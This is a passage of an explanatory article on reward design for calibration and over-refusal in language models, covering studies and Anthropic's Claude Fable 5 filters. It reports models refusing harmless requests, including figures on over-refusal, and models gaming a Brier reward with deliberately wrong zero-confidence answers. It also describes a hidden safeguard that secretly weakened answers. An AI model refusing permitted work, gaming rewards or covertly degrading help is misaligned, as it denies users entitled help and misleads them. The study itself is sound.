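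| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence beats even an honest attempt that is 90% likely to succeed. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this failure in training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions from supplied documents, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder. These are the percentages of right answers:

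| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, equal weights | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier, Brier at double weight | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At double weight, a wrong answer with zero confidence scores better than a real attempt that has less than a 50% chance of being right. The model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but had no clear effect on another.

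Che and colleagues recommend a weight α above 1, because at exactly 1 the incentive to improve disappears when both accuracy and confidence are zero. Equal weights have worked in practice, though. On all four of their datasets, Tan and colleagues' model trained with equal weights stayed within about two points of its accuracy when trained for correctness alone. A weight above 1 therefore looks like a safety margin, most useful for a model that starts with almost no right answers.

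### How well the repair works

Che and colleagues simulated the two approaches with a penalty of 4.5 at three levels of signal quality. The best possible policy would answer 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9% of questions at those levels. The policies that reported confidence answered 3.4%, 24.6% and 44.2%, while those that could abstain during training answered none.

In the language-model experiment, with α = 2, coverage for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% across three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.05.

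All of these runs used one model family and short factual questions. The collapse experiment also relied on a fixed choice at the first token, so it doesn't show whether a model that can refuse in its own words, at any point in its output, would collapse in the same way. Che and colleagues' proof doesn't cover an ordinary transformer either, because it assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters.

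The confidence in these runs came from a linear probe on the model's internal state. Confidence the model states in words may be harder to use. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and state their confidence, and later asked them whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' token probabilities. Stated confidence usually predicted the later choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness.

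Kumaran did not train the models to report confidence, but training can make these reports more reliable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained models to state their confidence, using a reward that weighted correctness and the Brier score equally. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On unfamiliar datasets the gap was 0.21, much worse than on HotpotQA but still better than the 0.46 after training for correctness alone.

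*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes GRPO favour overconfident predictions, and that removing this division leaves the updates approximately unbiased.

A simpler option is to train only for accuracy and fit a confidence estimator afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with GRPO and a linear probe, then adjusted the probe's threshold to match the coverage of models trained to abstain. The share of answers that were wrong averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it was about five points. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate averaged 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

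Zhang and colleagues also found that TruthRL's advantage over thresholding the original model came mainly from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. The original model had got about 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. An estimator that measured how much the original model's repeated answers differed in meaning did about as well, at roughly 85%. Accuracy training often made the model's confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama, so a developer who uses a probe should refit it after each round of training.

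## Refusal training and harmless requests

Developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning them on harmful prompts paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals in reinforcement learning. The models then often refuse harmless requests that share words or phrasing with the harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which the open model Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), on the grounds that it could not help to harm "any living being".

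When a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, refusing a harmless one is a false positive and answering a harmful one is a miss. Separate filters that block requests can make the same errors, but refusal training changes the model itself.

### Measuring both errors

Two sets of test prompts are standard. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful prompts, many of them written as close counterparts of the harmless ones. OR-Bench is machine-generated and has 655 harmful prompts and 80,359 harmless ones that resemble unsafe prompts. Its harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, is still difficult for strong models.

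Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 open models on both sets, and on two others about demographic groups, and had another language model classify the responses. Here are five of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
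| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is almost no guide to how it handles harmful prompts. But this result depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without it, their figures give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With only 20 models, that correlation could be due to chance.

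Even if the two errors are only weakly correlated across models, a developer may be unable to reduce one in a given model without increasing the other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven directions in a model's internal activations, each associated with a different kind of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete request. Although the directions were clearly distinct, pushing the activations along any of them raised both correct and false refusals. This resembles lowering the threshold for refusing without improving the model's ability to detect which requests it should refuse. Qwen-2.5-7B's low rates of both errors suggest that better detection is possible.

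Measurements of false refusals are more reliable than measurements of unsafe answers. When Al Hasan and Biswas used a second judge model, the two judges' false-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their unsafe-answer rates correlated at only 0.36. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe and the other rated 1.12% unsafe. False-refusal rates also depend on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but 4.2% on XSTest, while the European model Teuken refused 4.6% on OR-Bench and 11.1% on XSTest.

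Sometimes a single word seems to trigger a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### Cues learned from harmful prompts

A harmful training prompt contains much harmless wording. If a model learns to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video, the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" precede the refusal as reliably as the deceptive intent does. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

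To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent and keep the rest. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused requests, on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 3.6% to 100%. When harmless examples received 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.4% of the rewrites, and 45.4% of versions reworded to be much less similar to the originals.

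Developers commonly add harmless examples from general sets of everyday instructions, such as Alpaca. These examples may differ from the harmful prompts in topic and phrasing as well as intent, so a model can tell the two sets apart without learning to recognise harm. Xue and colleagues instead trained on 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, and compared them with about 22,000 from Alpaca.

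They tested three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model directly on refusals. A "prefilled" version put a short agreeable phrase before each refusal, so the model learned to refuse even after starting to comply. The reinforcement learning version used a rule to check whether a response was harmful. The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of harmless requests refused, and the last shows the percentage of harmful requests not refused.

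| Model and method | Harmless data | Everyday requests | School maths | JailbreakBench (harmless half) | OR-Bench-Hard | SorryBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 uncensored | Before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Supervised | Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 96 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Supervised | Matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 56 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 67 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
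| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4 | 0.0 | 18 | 57.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 uncensored | Before training | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6 | 10.4 | 90.7 |
| Supervised | Alpaca | 43.3 | 30.4 | 90 | 99.6 | 0.5 |
| Supervised | Matched | 15.0 | 0.0 | 75 | 51.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 | Before training | 7.8 | 0.2 | 56 | 4.9 | 47.6 |
| Prefilled | Alpaca | 33.3 | 51.2 | 92 | 99.9 | 18.2 |
| Prefilled | Matched | 12.2 | 1.0 | 39 | 55.3 | 25.1 |

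The SorryBench figures for Llama 2 come from a harder, adversarial version of the test.

After supervised training with Alpaca, the uncensored Llama 3 refused almost 96% of school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, compared with 1% after training with the matched data. Models trained with the matched data did at least as well as those trained with Alpaca on every test of harmless requests in the table, although they usually still refused more of these requests than before refusal training. They also answered more harmful requests, with the largest increase, from 8.2% to 25.3%, under reinforcement learning.

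The comparisons with the original models show only that Alpaca did not prevent the false refusals, not that it caused them. Xue and colleagues have more direct evidence that similarity matters. When they replaced the matched examples for Llama 3 with looser paraphrases, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and to 60.3% with the loosest paraphrases. The share of harmful requests that got past the model fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively.

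All these rates come from searching responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A vague or unhelpful response without such a phrase therefore counts as compliance, which is scored as a failure if the request was harmful and a success if it was harmless.

### How refusals spread through shared parameters

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why models still refuse harmless prompts when the training data labels those prompts correctly. They measured the gradients that different kinds of examples produced in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful prompts were similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, so their effects added up, while gradients from harmless prompts were more scattered.

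Suppose a harmless prompt looks risky. Let m be the log-probability of refusing it minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. One training step on harmful prompts, with gradient h and learning rate η, changes m by approximately

η × h · (g_refuse − g_help)

The gradient g_refuse would train the model to refuse the harmless prompt, and g_help would train it to answer. The dot product measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found that h, the gradient for refusing harmful prompts, was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also pushes the model towards refusing the harmless one.

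In plots of the model's internal representations, harmful prompts and risky-looking harmless ones were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more and more in later layers. This suggests that the model has information that could tell them apart but uses it less in later layers. The plots are weaker evidence than the gradient measurements because they only show a two-dimensional summary.

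GOAL makes two changes to supervised training. It finds the ten directions that account for most of the harmful prompts' gradients, and removes the components along those directions from the updates for harmless prompts that look risky. It also adds a loss that separates the model's representations of the two kinds of prompt. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful prompts unchanged, because weakening them might make the model less safe. Those updates therefore still push the model towards refusing harmless prompts, and GOAL has to counteract this through the other updates.

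Of the 500 training examples, 200 were harmful, 200 were clearly harmless and 100 were harmless but looked risky. The next table compares GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Entries are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard answered: before | Fine-tuned | GOAL | Harmful prompts handled safely: before | Fine-tuned | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
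| Llama-2-7B | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

For the Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and GOAL added 11 to 14 points. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning made false refusals slightly more common, while GOAL reduced them. Each half of the method helped by itself, but the two together helped more. Some of the risky-looking training examples came from OR-Bench-Hard, so the gains there partly reflect practice on similar prompts. On OKTest, which supplied no training examples, Llama-2-7B answered 76.0% of harmless prompts before fine-tuning, 92.3% after it and 97.0% with GOAL.

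These old models already had refusal habits from earlier safety training, so the experiment mostly shows how to repair over-refusal. Xue and colleagues' experiments on uncensored models show how it arises.

### Changing what the reward pays for

Matched data and gradient corrections change how a model learns from its examples. Other methods change the reward, so that needless refusals are penalised or extra caution earns no further reward.

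Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. Annotators ranked pairs of answers on each quality independently, and the researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness (the reward) and another to predict harm (the cost). The policy then maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. In practice, training maximises

reward − λ × (cost + d)

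where d sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the policy meets the limit. A fixed penalty keeps paying for extra caution however safe the model already is. Here the payment shrinks as λ falls, and the helpfulness reward can then push the model away from needless refusals.

The limit applies to the average, so safe answers can offset a rare but serious failure. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but used the average because it is hard to guarantee that every possible answer is safe with reinforcement learning.

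*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that revise this constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

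#### Rules that penalise needless refusals

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe an extreme case of over-refusal in a baseline they built for another method. They trained a reward model on human rankings of answers, then trained a language model against it. The language model achieved a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set.

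The needless refusals came from a gap in the rankings used to train the reward model. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-ranked answers, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up just 1% of its training set. Adding a low-ranked refusal to the answers for every harmless prompt fixed the problem.

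Rule-based rewards give the language model feedback directly. A grading model estimates whether a response has specific properties, such as refusing, judging the user or containing disallowed content. Rules state which properties are desirable for each type of request. A weighted sum of the grades is added to the ordinary helpfulness reward. If the language model refuses a harmless request during training, the rules penalise the refusal immediately.

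Below, an automated grader assessed responses to unsafe prompts from real users, and human reviewers assessed refusals of harmless prompts.

| Training | Unsafe prompts given disallowed content | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| With corrected human safety data | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 4.0% | 3.0% |

If half of the risky-looking requests were harmful, the model trained on human safety data would be the better of the last two only if a harmful answer were more than about three times as bad as a needless refusal. That seems likely for the most dangerous requests but not for many others.

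Changing the share of training prompts that the model should refuse also reduced either false refusals or harmful answers and increased the other. This is expected, because making one kind of prompt more common has the same effect as raising the penalty for errors on it. Smaller, less accurate grading models produced more false refusals with about the same level of safety. A developer who sees over-refusal should therefore check the grader before lowering the penalty for harmful answers.

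#### Grading the answer instead of the decision

Rule-based rewards still sorted requests into types that the model should answer or refuse. But many requests, especially in biology and computer security, have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

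Safe completions, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5, reward the content of the final answer. The reward is

helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't assist or a safer alternative. Suppose a detailed answer is fully helpful but clearly unsafe, a bare refusal is safe but scores 0.1 for helpfulness, and a safe general explanation scores 0.6. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the general explanation wins. Under refusal training, the model would instead have earned its reward for making the right choice between answering and refusing.

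Multiplying the scores also lets a model raise its reward by giving up a little safety for more helpfulness. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would score higher than the general explanation. The method therefore depends on the grader giving low enough safety scores to borderline violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

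Among safe responses, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose by more than one point for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless ones. Most of the gain therefore came from better ways of declining, so this experiment is weaker evidence that the method reduces false refusals.

When safe-completion models failed, they tended to fail less seriously. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to biology prompts, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair shifted in the same direction.

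Later research has continued to replace bare refusals with explanations and alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards constructive responses without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Reasoning models could in principle work out whether a suspicious request is harmful before they respond. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models seldom explored much in their reasoning. Most of the reasoning stayed safe throughout. When it became harmful, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

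SEAR trains a model to consider the harmful interpretation of a request and still give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward rises with the harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a cap, and with the safety of the final answer. On harmless prompts, the model earns reward for being helpful and not refusing. Examining what a harmful version of a request would involve is meant to help the model recognise when a request is merely ambiguous, and answer it.

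Kim and Kumar first summed the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole output. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew far more harmful than it needed to be. The harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. They explain that safe answers were much easier to learn, so the reasoning reward dominated once the answers were safe. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably made this worse, because nearly all the variation in reward within each group then came from the reasoning reward.

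They then trained the model only on outputs whose answers were not yet fully safe. The reasoning became less harmful instead of more harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually occurred together in the starting model.

The version that worked calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, each from its own reward, so each reward affects only the tokens in its own part. Reasoning on harmful prompts then became moderately more harmful, while the answers stayed safe.

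Kim and Kumar measured how often the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial harmful prompts, and how often it answered harmless prompts from XSTest and two similar sets. They combined the two rates by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Same rewards added together, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| Reward for safe answers only on harmful prompts, 1.5B | 0.892 |
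| TARS, an earlier reasoning-based method, 7B | 0.909 |

SEAR had the best average of the two rates among the models tested, and beat a model more than four times its size. But this kind of average favours models with uneven rates. A model that refused everything would score about 0.71, and one with rates of 100% and 80% would score slightly higher than one with 90% on both. Small differences in the score are therefore weak evidence of which error improved.

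SEAR also gave safer answers when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful prompts, its average safety score was 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for safe answers and 0.894 for the model trained on the sum of the two rewards. SEAR's lead over the summed-reward model is small, so most of the benefit on this test may come from rewarding harmful reasoning at all rather than from separating the two rewards.

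It's less clear that exploring harm caused the drop in false refusals. A grading model rated SEAR's reasoning about as relevant to the prompt as TARS's, which suggests that the harmful passages were not just filler. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploration might work better. SEAR's reasoning can contain harmful material even when its answer is safe, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users.

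## Safety filters and the cost of false alarms

A safety filter is a separate classifier that screens requests and answers and blocks the ones it flags. Unlike refusal training, it doesn't change the model, so its mistakes can't spread through shared parameters, and a developer can adjust it without retraining the model. But the developer still has to balance missed harmful content against false alarms.

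Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately oversensitive filters. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's launch post lists three filtered areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (large-scale attempts to extract a model's abilities to train a competing one). A fourth safeguard, against helping rivals build leading AI models, worked differently at first.

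Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic, and a language model then examines what the probe flags. Two stages can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier one-in-a-thousand example, only about 9% of the detector's flags were correct. Adding a second, equally accurate stage would raise that to about 91%, while the share of cases missed would rise from 1% to 2%. These figures assume that the stages make independent mistakes, and the gain is smaller if the same harmless requests confuse both.

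In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. In the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software, the filter blocked flagged requests and returned a reason, unless the developer had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Falling back to a weaker answer instead of refusing makes a false alarm less harmful, which justifies a more sensitive filter. Suppose missing a harmful request does 1,000 units of harm and refusing a harmless one does 10. The filter should then block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If a weaker answer reduces the harm of a false alarm to 1 unit, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

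### Which rate belongs to which safeguard

Anthropic has published several low percentages for these models, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Share of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions | Triggers of the visible filters, all areas together |
| About 0.03% | Traffic | Requests affected by the original, hidden safeguard on AI development |
| 0.03% | Harmless test prompts | Refusals by Mythos 5, without Fable's filters |
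| 0.01% (API), 0.49% (claude.ai) | Harmless test prompts | Refusals by Fable 5 with filters and fallback active |
| 0% (API), 0.34% (claude.ai) | Harmless test prompts | Refusals by Fable 5.1 with its production filters off |

The two 0.03% figures are unrelated. The under-5% figure includes both correct triggers and false alarms, but most triggers were probably false alarms. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and 5% of sessions triggered a filter, at most 2% of those triggers would be correct.

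The test prompts cover sensitive but acceptable requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of them, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, so the model had learned few needless refusals. Fable 5's refusal rates were also low, but they are a poor measure of how often its filters flagged prompts. If a filter flagged a harmless prompt and Opus 4.8 answered it, the user got a weaker answer but the test recorded no refusal.

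The higher rates on claude.ai probably come from the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows a similar gap when the production filters are off.

The Fable 5 card also has evidence on how often the filters fail to catch misuse. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%, after an average of 27 turns.

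### What outside testers found

Several organisations ran into the filters while trying to measure Fable 5's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It ran its tests with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, then rescored them, counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The filters must have flagged at least 37.6% of these questions. The company's overall index, which covers mostly other subjects, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

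Agents' Last Exam gives agents long tasks with checkable outcomes. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and that the filters classed science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The two groups contained different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the harm done by the filters. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, but it would have been about 21.0% if 35% of tasks had been diverted, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.

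Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks in its index of ten tests, mostly on science questions.

These results are consistent with a rate below 5% of sessions, because the tests contain far more science than ordinary use does. Almost all the refusals on GPQA were presumably false alarms. The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret, because those tests may include tasks that Anthropic meant to block.

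### Youden's J

A common way to combine the two error rates is Youden's J, which Youden (1950) proposed in *Index for Rating Diagnostic Tests*:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

For a filter, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Youden's J is the first rate minus the second. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that flags everything or nothing scores 0. When either harmful or harmless requests are rare, a filter that treats every request the same way may still have high accuracy.

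J does not depend on the base rate, because each of its two rates describes only one class. This makes it useful for comparing detectors across test sets with different mixtures, but it hides how many false alarms a filter will raise in use. Here are two hypothetical filters applied to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 99% | 85% |
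| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 85 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1% | 46% |

Filter A has the higher J. It catches 14 more harmful requests but flags 9,890 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 706 times as bad as a false alarm.

To see what J assumes about costs, let π be the base rate. The average cost per request is

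π × c_FN × (1 − true-positive rate) + (1 − π) × c_FP × false-positive rate

Maximising J is guaranteed to minimise this cost only when π × c_FN equals (1 − π) × c_FP. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the two are equal when a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who chooses the threshold with the highest J has adopted this ratio, perhaps without knowing it.

J also depends on which harmless requests the test includes. For Fable 5, a true-positive rate of 99.3% on ExploitBench and a false-positive rate below about 5% of sessions would give a J above 0.94. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different tests and count different things. On biology questions alone, the launch filter flagged almost everything, so both rates were close to 100% and J was close to zero.

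### The hidden safeguard

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's original description of the fourth safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer requests about building leading language models, but without the user knowing, Anthropic would make the answers less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or using a small set of additional trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

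Fortune (2026) reported that critics think a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a researcher who builds models wrote that they could no longer trust Fable 5 for that work. The researcher found the visible filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic had the right to use them.

Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and made the safeguard visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes the company's explanation that a visible filter takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden filter could target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

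That reasoning accounted for how often false alarms happened, but not fully for the harm each one did. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, choose another model or complain, whereas a user who gets a secretly weakened answer may mistake it for the model's best effort and build on it. Because the safeguard was hidden, even researchers it never affected had reason to doubt their results. False alarms were also harder for users to report, which would have made the 0.03% estimate hard to check.

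### Why Anthropic accepted so many false alarms

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look almost harmless. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

In biology, the company went further and blocked almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that legitimate research can look the same as dangerous work, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they missed out on a better model but didn't lose one they already had.

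This is a reasonable case for flagging liberally within one subject, at least for a while. It depends on a miss being far worse than a false alarm, and Anthropic has not published a ratio between the two harms that outsiders could dispute.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also matters. A later Anthropic post sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
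- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), which it should block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The filter allows many of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which it isn't meant to block.

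Blocking a professional tester who has permission therefore counts as correct, although for that user it is a false alarm. Anthropic can reduce false alarms for such users by changing which requests it intends to block, without making the filter better at telling requests apart.

### How the filters changed

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity filter. This first revision of the filter flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

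On August 7, Anthropic replaced its biology filter after rewriting the rules that define allowed and blocked content, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The drop was largest for everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the filter. A more lenient classifier would also produce fewer fallbacks, but Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which suggests that at least part of the drop came from better detection.

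Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept the biology filters and revised the cybersecurity ones. The revised filters let users search for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the filters for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

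For dual-use work, Anthropic has begun checking who the user is. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and life sciences research that vetted organisations can use through verification programmes. The same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a verified laboratory, so verification adds information that the wording may lack.

### People who search for rare targets

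Human screeners also look for rare targets, but they tend to miss them rather than raise false alarms. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

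People may have made some of these misses by accidentally giving the wrong response. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous response, the effect largely disappeared (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in harder searches, including simulated baggage screening (*Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*).

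Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. No patient's care depended on that session, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

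In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the effect came from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, not a loss of ability to see one. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback restored a better threshold, much as resampling does in training. In *Homo Economicus in Visual Search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) found that larger rewards for detection could also offset rarity. Both results fit the payoff table, where changing the payoffs can have the same effect as changing the base rates.

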